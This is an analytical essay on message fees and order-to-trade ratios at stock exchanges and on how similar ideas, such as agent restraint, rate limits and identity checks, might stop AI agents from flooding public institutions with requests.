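The order-to-trade ratio is the number of messages (orders, changes and cancellations) a trader sends for each completed trade. In September 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging traders whose ratio exceeded 70 over a month. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, put the fee at 0.05 kroner, then a little under one American cent, for each message above the limit.

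Suppose a trader makes 10,000 trades in a month and sends a million messages that count towards the ratio. With that many trades, the first 700,000 messages are free, and the trader pays 15,000 kroner for the other 300,000. The trader could avoid the bill by sending 300,000 fewer messages or making about 4,300 more trades. Trades worth less than 500 kroner don't count, which makes it harder to get under the limit by making tiny trades.

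A corrective toll would apply to every message that burdens other people, but under Oslo's rule a trader with a ratio of 60 pays nothing for an extra message. Milan's exchange charged one euro cent for each order above a ratio of 100, with higher charges above 500 and 1,000, but capped the total at €1,000 per firm per day. A firm reached the cap after at most 100,000 excess orders, and any further orders that day were free, so the heaviest senders had the least financial reason to send fewer.

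| Market and start date | What traders paid for | Effect on messages | Effect on trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, October 2009 | All orders for share derivatives, above a set ratio | Ratio fell | Cheaper and easier |
| Canada, April 2012 | Every message | Down about 30% | Spreads up 9% |
| Milan, April 2012 | Orders above 100 per trade, counted daily | Average ratio fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less | Fewer shares on offer; spreads unchanged |
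| India, July 2012 | Algorithmic orders far from the latest price, above a set ratio | No change in overall ratio | No clear change |
| Oslo, September 2012 | Mainly orders cancelled within a second, above 70 per trade, counted monthly | Highest ratios fell by about a third | No significant change |

### Canada charged for every message

Canada's market regulator recovers its costs from traders. It billed them by trading volume until April 2012, when it started charging for each trade and each message. The message fee was about $0.00022. Malinova and colleagues estimate that the regulator spent $0.8–0.9 million a month on computing, and traders were sending about 3.3 billion messages a month, so the fee was close to the average cost of monitoring a message.

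Even so, the spread widened by more than the fees can explain. A typical order was for 200 shares, worth about $4,000. The researchers estimated that the fee for a trade rose by 3.3 cents and that 50 messages added another 1.1 cents. But investors who accepted an existing quote paid about 14 cents more on an order of that size. Most of the increase probably came from market makers updating their quotes less often and widening spreads to protect themselves. In the five minutes after a trade, prices also moved further against the trader who had posted the quote than they had before the fee.

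The size of the effect is surprising, because the fee cost the average busy trader only about $55 a day for messages. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty played a part. Until the first bills arrived in May, traders couldn't predict their share of the regulator's costs, because it depended on how many messages everyone else sent. The study compares only March with April. The fee applied to all Canadian shares at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison, although the researchers adjusted for swings in the American market.

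The 2013 paper found no significant change in the spreads that small investors paid, but it found that they lost more on their own limit orders. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) reports that a later version of the paper found these spreads rose by about nine cents per $1,000 traded.

Korajczyk and Murphy studied 1.2 million large trades, many of them probably by pension and mutual funds. A fund buying millions of dollars' worth of shares splits the order into small pieces. Fast traders can detect the first pieces, then raise their prices or buy the same shares before the fund has finished. After the fee was introduced, the part of trading costs that grows with the size of the trade fell by about 15%, while the fixed part rose by about 0.03% of the trade's value. Total costs rose for trades of less than about $2 million and fell for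 larger ones.

The funds whose past trades had been the most profitable saved the most, which suggests that fast traders had been profiting from those funds' research. So the fee reduced one harm of cheap messages, but smaller investors lost some of the benefit of fast quoting.

### Milan and Oslo got different results

Friederich and Payne made a better comparison for Milan. They matched 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and followed both groups for two months before and after the charge began. Changes that affected all of Europe should therefore cancel out.

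The value of shares on offer in Milan fell by about 20% at the best prices, and by about 30% across the five best prices on each side. A trade also moved the price about 45% further than before. Someone buying a few shares would hardly have noticed, because the spread stayed about the same, but a large buyer would have used up the cheapest offers sooner. Jørgensen and colleagues say the study found a 15% rise in spreads, but the accepted version of the paper does not report that.

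Friederich and Payne found that the number of shares on offer also fell across all exchanges combined. The activity had therefore not simply moved to rival exchanges, which had no such charge and handled almost a fifth of trading in Italian shares. The damage may have been temporary, since a study covering a longer period found no significant effect on liquidity or volatility.

The charge affected few firms. In the four months before it started, only seven members of the exchange had an average daily ratio above 100, and one had a ratio of 1,947. For a firm trading on that scale, €1,000 a day is not much. Friederich and Payne suspect that these firms cut their orders because they feared the regulator would do something harsher if they didn't. The results may therefore be due more to that threat than to the charge itself.

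Italy went further in 2013, with a 0.02% tax on the value of orders that traders changed or cancelled within half a second. It applied when such orders made up more than 60% of a trader's orders in a day. Cancelling a €10,000 order could then cost €2, 200 times the exchange's basic charge. The tax on a quote rises in proportion to its value, but large and small quotes take the exchange about the same effort to process. The tax therefore poorly reflects the cost of message traffic, and it discourages the large quotes that big investors need.

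The Oslo exchange tried to exempt useful orders from its fee. Orders that stayed in the book unchanged for more than a second didn't count towards the fee, nor did changes that improved the price or the quantity on offer. When a share's value rises and a market maker raises both its buying and selling prices, the higher buying price is an improvement for sellers, so only the change to the selling price can count. For a market maker that keeps the same spread, at most half of its updates therefore count towards the fee.

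Jørgensen and colleagues compared each trader's ratio in each share in May and in September, the first month of the charge. Only 64 of the 2,375 ratios were above 50 in May, and these were 36% lower on average in September. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because a trader with an unusually high ratio one month tends to have a more normal one later.

They also compared shares that had attracted many messages per trade with those that had attracted few. The ratio fell by about 11 more in the first group, but the difference could be due to chance, and spreads, quantities on offer and volatility showed no significant difference. Jørgensen and colleagues credit the exemptions for the lack of harm, which is plausible, but a charge that hardly changed total message traffic wouldn't have done much harm anyway. They also didn't measure how much the exchange or its members saved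 on computing, so it isn't clear that the charge achieved its purpose.

### India charged for orders twice

In 2009, some members of India's National Stock Exchange were sending so many orders for derivatives, such as contracts to buy a share at a later date, that they slowed down everyone else's orders. The exchange charged a fee to all members with a high ratio of orders to trades and exempted no type of order.

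*When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, measured the fee's effect by comparing 39 shares that had futures contracts with 39 similar shares that didn't. Order-to-trade ratios fell in the futures market, and trading there became easier. Traders who posted quotes lost less to others who were faster or better informed. Some of the message traffic moved to the share market, where the exchange didn't charge the fee.

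This is the most encouraging of the five results. The Indian exchange had limited infrastructure and was already seeing delays, so the result fits the queueing examples, in which an extra request does the most harm when a service is close to full capacity. However, the researchers had to leave out most of the most heavily traded shares, because nearly all of those had futures and the researchers couldn't find similar shares without futures to compare them with.

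In 2012, India's securities regulator, SEBI, ordered its own charge because it was worried about the growth of algorithmic trading. The charge exempted market makers and any order within 1% of the latest price. Traders responded by placing more of their orders inside that band, and neither the overall ratio of orders to trades nor the ease of trading changed. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a charge works better when it addresses an identified problem than when it responds to general unease about algorithms.

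SEBI doubled the charge in 2013 and barred traders with a ratio above 500 from trading for the first 15 minutes of the next day. It later reserved this ban for traders who reached a ratio of 2,000 three times in 30 days.

SEBI's latest change, *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), greatly narrows the charge. Since 6 April 2026, it has exempted orders for share options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share at a set price) that are within 40% or 20 rupees of the option's latest price, whichever is wider. The band used to be 0.75%, according to MSEI, a smaller Indian exchange. MSEI kept its existing penalties for orders outside the band.

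For an option that last traded at 100 rupees, the exempt band has grown from 75 paise to 40 rupees either side. For one that last traded at 10 rupees, every order priced at 30 rupees or less is now exempt. Few serious orders for options will fall outside the new band, so the charge will do little to limit how many are placed. The old band may have been too narrow, because the price of a cheap option can easily move by more than 0.75% between two trades.

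India still has other limits. In SEBI's 2026 *Consultation Paper on Draft Circular for Trading Software and Technology*, exchanges cite caps on orders per second and monitoring of order-to-trade ratios as reasons to allow more algorithmic trading in small commodity contracts. SEBI also requires exchanges to have at least twice the capacity they expect to need for peak trading in commodity derivatives.

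The European Union chose a cap instead of a uniform charge. Since January 2018, its exchanges have had to limit each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades, but they can set the limit themselves. The ratio is total orders divided by trades, minus one, so 1,000 orders and ten trades give a ratio of 99. Exchanges calculate it by number and by volume, and a member breaks the rule by exceeding either limit. They count volume as well so that a trader can't hide a few very large cancelled orders among many small completed ones.

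### Changing the rules of the race

A charge on messages leaves the race for stale quotes in place, and it can make it more expensive for market makers to protect themselves. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose to remove most of the reward for speed by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. It would work as follows:

1. The exchange divides the day into very short intervals, such as a tenth of a second.
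2. During each interval, traders can send, change or cancel orders, but they can't see one another's new orders.
3. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price, and finds the price at which the two amounts match.
4. Everyone who offered to pay more than this price, or to sell for less, trades at this one price. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, the exchange fills only some of them, without favouring those that arrived earlier in the interval.
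5. The exchange publishes the result, and unfilled orders go into the next auction unless traders cancel them.

If a market maker is offering 500 shares at £10.02 when their value rises to £10.10, the fastest buyer in a continuous market gets them for £10.02. In a batch auction, the market maker normally has time to cancel the offer before the interval ends. If it doesn't, several buyers compete for the shares on price instead of speed and push the price up towards £10.10, so the market maker loses little.

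Being faster still helps if news arrives just before an auction. Suppose one firm reacts a ten-thousandth of a second sooner than another. With auctions every tenth of a second, the advantage matters only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval.

Budish and colleagues support their argument with data on two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York. When one price moved before the other, a fast trader could profit from the gap. Between 2005 and 2011, as firms spent a great deal on speed, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 thousandths of a second to seven, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

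Races between trading firms are hard to count from ordinary market data, which show only the winner. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used London Stock Exchange records from 2015 that also included failed messages, such as an order to buy shares that someone else had just bought. They looked for moments when several firms tried to accept or cancel the same quotes at almost the same time and at least one failed.

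Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race per minute. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms made up more than 80% of the winners and losers. Each race was worth very little, but together they cost investors about 5p for every £1,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

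The worldwide figure of $5 billion is based on the assumption that other markets resemble London's, and some of it is a transfer between traders, not money wasted on speed. The estimate of one race per minute is more reliable because it comes directly from the exchange's records. It shows that a lot of trading depends on differences in speed that are useless to investors.

Batch auctions make investors wait for the next auction, although a delay of a tenth of a second matters little to most of them. A more serious obstacle is that traders want to trade where others do, so an exchange that switches alone risks losing business to a rival that trades continuously. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading.

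A speed bump is a smaller change, which delays orders slightly before the exchange processes them. The American exchange IEX uses a delay of 350 millionths of a second. If the delay applies to orders that accept quotes but not to cancellations, market makers have extra time to cancel outdated quotes before other traders accept them. They can also use that time to cancel quotes when an investor has just started buying elsewhere, which makes their quotes less reliable.

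The evidence on speed bumps is mixed. Aggarwal and colleagues cite two studies of a Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha. One found that its speed bump made trading worse there and on other exchanges, while the other found that trading became slightly easier but the exchange lost a lot of business.

### Could public institutions use a similar ratio?

Exchanges can charge heavy senders because they know who sends each order. In Canada, every order carries an identifier, and 94 of the 3,516 identifiers in Malinova and colleagues' data accounted for 82% of the messages. If a tax office charged only heavy senders, the charge would miss 10,000 homeowners who each send one AI-written appeal. Gmail's bulk-sender rules would miss most personal agents for the same reason.

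It is also harder to decide what should count as the equivalent of a completed trade outside an exchange. On an exchange, a trade happens when another trader accepts the price, and the exchange doesn't decide whether that happens. A benefits office grants or refuses requests itself, so it would profit from refusing valid ones, as it would if it could keep deposits. A ratio of appeals to successes also couldn't be calculated for someone whose only appeal failed.

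A ratio makes more sense for companies whose agents contact businesses for many users. A restaurant booking service could count the enquiries each company's agents make per completed booking, and charge the company for any above a limit. Most enquiries would come from a few companies, as with orders on an exchange, and restaurants would gain nothing by turning down good bookings.

Exemptions could protect useful requests, as they were meant to in Oslo. A council that wanted fewer duplicate reports could exempt the first report of a pothole and count only later ones. But software quickly adapts to exemptions. India's traders, for example, moved their orders inside the exempt band. If an office exempted requests of up to one page, agents would soon split a ten-page complaint into ten requests.

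## Will agents hold back on their own, or can they be built to?

Exchanges and email providers impose external limits on software. The companies that make AI agents could also build restraint into the agents, so that an agent would, for example, accept a fair refusal or wait for a quiet hour to call. Most work on AI alignment asks whether a system does what its user or developer intends. An agent can pass that test and still add to a collective loss. Loosemore's agent would have served him faithfully by filing his 12p appeal, but other homeowners would have waited longer for their own appeals to be heard. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues more generally that many AI systems could together make the world worse even if each had some incentive to prevent it.

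### Why each user wants a persistent agent

Suppose 100 people use the same complaints office. Each can choose a restrained agent, which accepts a first refusal, or a persistent one, which keeps pressing. A persistent agent wins its user an extra £10 on average, but the extra work it creates for the office causes delays that cost each of the other 99 people 20p.

| Other people with persistent agents | Result with a restrained agent | Result with a persistent agent |
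|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £10 |
| 50 | −£10 | £0 |
| 99 | −£19.80 | −£9.80 |

A user is £10 better off with the persistent agent, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each user ends up £9.80 worse off than if everyone had chosen a restrained agent.

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) also treat the choice of an agent as a game. In their example, two parties send agents to bargain over a contract. Each picks a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool for looking up market prices, which improves the deal but also gives that party a larger share of it. With the payoffs they assume, the first party does best with the cheap model and the second with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other chooses. Each ends up with 3.90, although they would have got 3.91 and 4.23 if both had used strong models without the tool.

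### Do agents avoid crowds by themselves?

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of AI agents choose between two identical roads every day. A road took 60 minutes if half the group used it and 100 if everyone did. Each agent saw a record of its own last five trips. The groups differed in what else they learned each morning.

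| Daily announcement | 50 GPT agents | 20 GPT agents | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | – | – |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | 73 min | 62 min |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 min | – | – |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 min | 96 min | 62 min |

After the warning, about 96% of the agents in the larger groups used the same road, apparently to avoid congestion that never formed on the other. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. None of the ten groups broke this pattern in 100 rounds. Without any announcement, the agents instead crowded onto the road that had just been faster. In one run, 29 were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 on the same road.

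These agents also served their own users badly. A more self-interested agent would have switched to the empty road, shortening other drivers' trips as well as its own user's. The problem arose because copies of one model reacted to the same news in the same way. In the 12 all-human groups, some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, which may be why those groups stayed near balance.

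The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting the original GPT model reason before it answered reduced the average under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, so better models won't necessarily solve this.

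In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's average travel time was 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that real users who delegate to agents might be worse off in this way without noticing, because the group's average looks better than it does with agents alone.

### Worse than flipping coins

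*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studies agents that can stay away, unlike those in the road game, who all have to travel. Three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a service that can handle only one or two of them. An agent gains a point if it asks when there is room or holds back when there isn't, and otherwise loses a point. With four agents and room for two, too many asked in 72.5% of rounds when the agents used larger models and in 53.8% when they used smaller ones. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, they would overload the service in only 31.25% of rounds.

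The comparison with coins is a little unfair, because the agents' instructions were to maximise their own scores. If the other three flip coins, an agent wins half the time by asking and one time in eight by holding back, so a self-interested agent asks. If all four ask with the same probability, asking and holding back become equally good only when that probability reaches about 65%, and the service is then overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as badly as self-interested agents would. The larger models did worse, but Mori and Johnson caution that their 43 runs also differed in other ways, such as the personality described in each agent's instructions.

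Agents that think alike are a problem even if each asks no more often than before. If the choices of any two of N agents have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the total is 1 + (N−1)ρ times what it would be if they chose independently. Suppose 100 agents each have an even chance of calling an office in a given hour. Independent agents will usually make between 40 and 60 calls in total. With a correlation of only 0.1, the usual range widens to between about 17 and 83. The average is still 50, but as in the queueing examples, bunched calls mean longer waits.

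*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar game with seven agents and room for one to six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, a mixture of different models that learned from their results overloaded the service more often than simple agents asking at random. When there was room for more than half, the mixture almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give all the cars the same cheap software, but should invest in varied agents that learn if it has five points.

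Calling these agents "sophisticated" is generous, because they used very small, old models such as GPT-2. The models only forecast the next round's demand, and a separate program turned each forecast into a decision. The simple agents also had an advantage, because Johnson set their chance of asking to match the available room.

Johnson also reports that some agents won 84% of rounds while the service was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and describes this as individuals profiting from collective failure. But an agent also wins by staying away when the service is overloaded. The service had room in at most 8.5% of rounds, so at least about nine in ten of those wins came from staying away and getting no service.

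### How far do small games speak for real institutions?

That scoring rule is the biggest difference from real life. A homeowner whose agent doesn't appeal gets no refund, however crowded the appeals office is, so real users have a stronger reason to go ahead than the agents in these games did. The agents in the games are also told the demand after every round, while an agent that emails a tax office rarely learns how many others did so that day. In the games the software decides whether to make a claim, whereas in real life a person usually does.

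The findings about correlation probably carry over better. Millions of people may soon rely on a few companies' agents, and if all of those agents learn that a clinic's phones are quietest at two o'clock, two o'clock will become the busiest time. Developers could prevent this by having agents pick a random time for anything that isn't urgent. Mori and Johnson similarly recommend having a language model set the general policy and a random draw decide each action. Random timing would inconvenience users very little, but it wouldn't reduce the number of calls, and an office with too few staff for the week's work will fall behind even if the calls arrive evenly.

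### What OpenAI asks of its agents

OpenAI trains its models to follow the published rules in its *Model Spec* (2025). Under these rules, agents should favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users", and keep each action proportionate to its goal. Users and developers can't override these principles. OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It has since revised the text twice, most recently in August 2026, but its summaries of the changes mention other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers.

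Read literally, the rule covers congestion, because the official who has to read an appeal is a non-user. But OpenAI's examples are about unpleasant surprises for the user, such as deleted emails, and the rule doesn't specify how many follow-up calls are proportionate to a £40 refund.

Another rule comes closer to limiting how long an agent keeps trying. It requires the agent and its user to agree on what the agent may do and when it must stop until the user approves a new agreement. OpenAI suggests keeping a record of the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. Developers could add a maximum number of contacts per institution to this record. In the earlier example of refused claims, agents nearly doubled the number of appeals by taking every losing case to a second stage. If agents had to ask before starting that stage, some users would drop the case, though perhaps not many,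 since approval takes one click.

Other rules favour the user. OpenAI's models must not act as enforcers of laws or morality, and must not refuse a request unless a higher-ranking rule requires it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own. It says that training models to follow only instructions OpenAI considers good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An agent that follows all these rules would probably still file a weak appeal if its user asked, but would try not to file it twice.

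A developer could instead tell agents to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. OpenAI already applies this test to refusals, saying its models shouldn't avoid a topic if many such refusals together could exclude some opinions from public debate. In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko tried such an instruction on agents sharing limited computing resources. It partly worked, but the results depended on how the instruction defined the agent, and weaker models sometimes seemed to do better.

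The answer also depends on how the agent describes what it is about to do. An agent that asks "What if everyone appealed?" has a reason not to file any appeal. If it asks instead "What if everyone whose tax band is higher than all their neighbours' appealed?", it has little reason to hold back, because the system exists to hear those appeals.

Rules about manners are easier to write. An agent can say at the start of a call that it is an AI and whom it represents, and it can stop calling a business that asks it to stop. A council could state on its website that it wants one message per case, and agents could comply. Disclosing that the caller is an AI doesn't prevent any calls, but it lets a clinic put agents in a slower queue. It also puts the agent's user at a disadvantage. The bot that told the London restaurateur it was an AI lost its user the table, which a bot that lied might have got.

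### Three objections to restraint

OpenAI expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be "less competitive in an open market". To see why, suppose one company supplies 60 of the 100 agents in the complaints office and makes them all restrained. Each of its customers gives up £10 but saves £11.80 because the other 59 agents have stopped pressing. Each is £1.80 better off, so a company with most of the market can in principle benefit its own customers through restraint. But any customer could gain another £10 by switching to a rival's persistent agent. If the company supplied only 30 of the 100 agents, restraint would leave each customer £4.20 worse off even if none of them switched.

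Restraint can also harm people with good claims. Most of the Scottish information appeals that ended in a formal decision succeeded at least in part, and every one was brought by someone who hadn't accepted a refusal. Mori and Johnson found that instructions to be cautious could greatly reduce overload. With three agents and room for one, cautious agents overloaded the service in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. However, about a quarter of all the agents in their experiments ended up asking rarely, and the longest stretch these agents went without being served averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them got nothing in 100 rounds, yet an office that looked only at its queue would consider the result a success.

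An agent could avoid this by holding back only weak claims, but then a company would have to decide which claims are weak. It would decide for millions of people, in private and without hearing the other side. It may also have interests of its own. A company that sells software to insurers, for example, has a reason to find insurance claims unconvincing. Lawyers face a similar conflict, since they owe loyalty to their clients but courts can punish them for frivolous filings. In their case, however, a judge decides what counts as frivolous and has to give reasons. An agent can reasonably tell its user that an appeal has a one-in-a-thousand chance and will take up an official's afternoon, but the case for letting it refuse to file the appeal is much weaker.

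### Mediators

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediators, who change the game so that self-interested users choose agents that are better for everyone. A mediator could be a platform, a regulator or the institution itself, and would have four main ways to do this.

The simplest approach is to ban a harmful option. In the bargaining example, banning the price tool raises the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second party's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would oppose the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can leave some parties worse off, and suggest ruling this out in some cases.

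A mediator can also pay people to choose differently, or charge them if they don't. Sometimes a promise to pay is enough. Suppose two sides' agents must use the same message format, but each side prefers a different one. If the mediator promises to compensate the first side whenever it uses its preferred format and the second doesn't, the first side can safely commit to that format. The second side then does best by using it too, so the mediator never has to pay.

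Private recommendations would work in the road game. If a mediator sent 25 agents to each road, every trip would take 60 minutes, and an agent that disobeyed would take 61.6 minutes, so none would have a reason to ignore the advice. A clinic could assign calling times to agents in the same way. This works because every agent still gets to call. If the clinic told half the agents not to call, each of them would gain by calling anyway.

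The remaining method is to control who learns what. Ezaki and colleagues tested something like this by warning only some agents and giving the rest yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 when five were warned and 95 when all 20 were. But people might soon stop believing an institution that deliberately told different people different things about its queues.

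Mediation requires someone who controls the agents or the service they want. A booking platform has that control, but a restaurant with one phone line has to rely on the companies that run the agents.

### Could common rules remove the competitive penalty?

If a law or an industry standard made every agent at the complaints office restrained, no company would lose customers by complying, and each user would be £9.80 better off than if all the agents were persistent. The rule would help even if it didn't reach everyone. If ten of the 100 users ran home-made persistent agents, the other 90 would lose £2 each, far less than the £9.80 they would lose if every agent were persistent. But those ten would come out £8.20 ahead, and others might copy them. CAN-SPAM failed against spammers who had nothing to lose by ignoring it, while Gmail's later rules worked better on businesses because Google could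 refuse their mail. A standard for agents would also need recipients, or someone acting for them, to notice violations and respond.

Companies might also struggle to agree on a standard. Each would want an exception for whatever its own agent does best, and rivals that agree to make their products less persistent could breach competition law. A regulator could set the standard instead.

Common rules resolve the objection about lost customers but not the other two. A law that limited everyone to one appeal would treat a family wrongly refused housing benefit the same as a homeowner with little basis for an appeal. A law against pressing weak claims would still leave companies to judge which claims are weak. Common rules suit conduct that an outsider can check without judging the claim, such as whether the agent said it was an AI, stopped when told to or called again with nothing new to report.

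These limits should apply to companies' agents too. If a customer's agent has to give up after two refusals but the company's chatbot can keep refusing, the company can make the customer's agent give up by refusing twice.

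## Can rate limits work when one person can run many agents?

An institution that can't rely on agents to hold back can set a rate limit, which caps how many requests one person, account or agent may make in a period. The software is simple. It counts requests, rejects or postpones any above the cap, and resets the count at the end of the period. It is harder to decide which person, account or agent a request should count against.

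Suppose a council sets a limit of five requests a month, and one resident runs 100 agents. The resident can submit 500 requests a month if the limit applies to each agent, but only five if it applies to each person.

| What the cap counts | Requests the resident can send | Honest users it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Email accounts | 500, from 100 free accounts | Few, since anyone can open another account |
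| Internet addresses | 500, from 100 addresses | Households, libraries and offices that share an address |
| Agents | 500, from 100 agents | People who use one agent for everything |
| Verified people | 5 | People who can't prove who they are |
| Cases | 5 for each case | People whose case drags on |

A Sybil attack uses many false identities to get round a per-person limit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who generated music automatically, streamed it from fake accounts and collected more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify.

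A stricter cap hurts honest people more than cheats. If the council cuts its limit from five requests a month to one, a resident with two real problems has to wait a month to report the second. The resident with 100 accounts can still send 100 requests, and can get back to 500 by opening 400 more accounts. Whether a limit works depends on the cost of an identity. At the original limit, a false identity that cost £6 and lasted a year would allow 60 requests at 10p each, which is less than the 12p that Loosemore's appeal would have cost him.

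Counting cases avoids the problem where a case is hard to invent, as with valuation appeals, but not with information requests.

### Proving who is behind a request

A digital identity is a login that a government or another trusted body has tied to one verified person. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding it to the services most exposed to flooding, because software can then enforce a cap on each claimant. The login can also fill in details the government already holds, which saves work for applicants and staff. Schmitz and colleagues count more than 100 jurisdictions with such systems, though some are far more developed than others.

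People without identity documents or a smartphone may be unable to register, and many of them depend heavily on public services. A login also lets the office see who is asking. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese campaign group, opposes limits on anonymous comments in public consultations. In *Government's alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025), the group argues that a government worker who disagreed with official policy would probably stay silent if they had to give their name. It recalls that in 2002, Japan's Defense Agency checked the identities of people who had requested information and circulated a list of them internally.

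Proof of personhood is meant to show that a real, unique person is behind a request without revealing who it is. It could work as follows:

1. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris.
2. The issuer puts a credential on the person's phone.
3. When the person's agent contacts the council, the phone produces a code. It is the same every time for that council and that month, but different for every other office.
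4. The council counts the requests that arrive with each code. It can't tell whose code it is or match it with codes that other offices receive.

A hundred agents using one credential would produce the same code, so they would share five requests. But an issuer that relies on passports excludes people who have none, and many people would refuse an iris scan. People can also lend or sell their credentials. If 99 friends lend theirs to the resident with 100 agents, the council could again receive 500 requests, apparently from 100 different people.

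Chan and colleagues also propose agent IDs, which would give each running copy of an agent a unique label, much like an aircraft's tail number. If the agent created sub-agents to share the work, their activity could be traced back to it. A council could then suspend an agent that kept resending a broken form without suspending everyone who used the same product.

An agent ID alone is a poor basis for a cap, because the resident in the example would have 100 of them. The council also needs what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, verifying a person or company and linking them to the agent. The verified party could be the user, or an insurer that has agreed to answer for some of the agent's actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

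These records also create risks. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal identity data, and that leaked activity logs would help attackers target an agent by showing which services it often uses. They are also cautious about certificates that vouch for an agent's behaviour. The company TRUSTe used to certify websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

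### Caps set by AI companies

AI companies already limit how much customers can use their models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the limits Anthropic sets for developers. On the lowest tier, each minute a customer can make 50 calls to a model and send it 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The highest tier allows 4,000 calls and up to ten million tokens per minute.

Even the lowest tier allows a lot of filings by the standards of a public office. If an agent needs 20 calls of 3,000 tokens each to prepare and file an appeal, it could file one every two minutes, or 720 a day. Companies use these limits for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out computing capacity, none of which requires them to consider the officials who receive the appeals.

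AI companies' rate limits often apply to a whole organisation, so a start-up with 10,000 users may have a single allowance for all of them. To protect institutions, an AI company could also limit each user to, for example, five messages a month to any one office. The office wouldn't have to identify anyone, because the company already knows which account sent each message.

But someone with accounts at four companies could send 20 messages. The companies could prevent this only by pooling their records, and all four would then know who had been contacting a debt adviser or a sexual health clinic. A user can also download an open model and run it at home. Ansari points out that nobody else can monitor a model that runs on a personal computer without a network service. The council can still count the messages it receives, whichever model wrote them, so an AI company's cap can supplement the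 council's own but can't replace it.

### Six grant applications a year

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, introduced a per-person cap on grant applications partly because of AI. Since 25 September 2025, it has accepted no more than six per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Ohio State University explains that renewals, resubmissions and revisions count towards the six, while applications for training and conference grants don't.

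The NIH justified its cap in the Federal Register (2025) by saying that some investigators had sent large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and that this could unfairly strain the review process. It acknowledged that people who averaged more than six a year accounted for a "relatively low" percentage of applications. According to a company blog post by Almeida (2026), the NIH also said that one investigator sent over 40 applications in a single round and that the cap affects only 1.3% of investigators.

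These figures predate the cap, so they suggest what it could achieve but don't show whether it worked. Suppose that out of 1,000 investigators, 13 send ten applications a year and the other 987 send two. The cap removes 52 of their 2,104 applications, or 2.5%. If AI then leads each of the 987 to send a third application, the total rises by 987 without any of them reaching the limit. The cap is much more effective against a single investigator who sends 40.

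Inventing a scientist is difficult, so false identities are less of a threat here, but real colleagues can divide applications among themselves. Wake Forest CTSI's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications & FAQ's* (2026) explains that an application counts towards an investigator's limit only if they are listed as a leader, alone or jointly. Two scientists can therefore submit six applications a year between them if they lead every project together, or 12 if they lead separate projects. UC Davis advises researchers near the limit to choose carefully whom they list as leaders. It also recommends applying to other funders, which would shift some of the reviewing work to them.

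### Blocking addresses in Japan

The translated note *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025) cites a Sankei News report that 46 people submitted 3,940 comments to Japan's consultation on its energy plan, and that the economy ministry suspected they had used AI. They averaged 86 comments each and accounted for about a tenth of the total. A limit of five per person would have removed 3,710 of these comments, but officials would still have had to process the other nine-tenths of the total.

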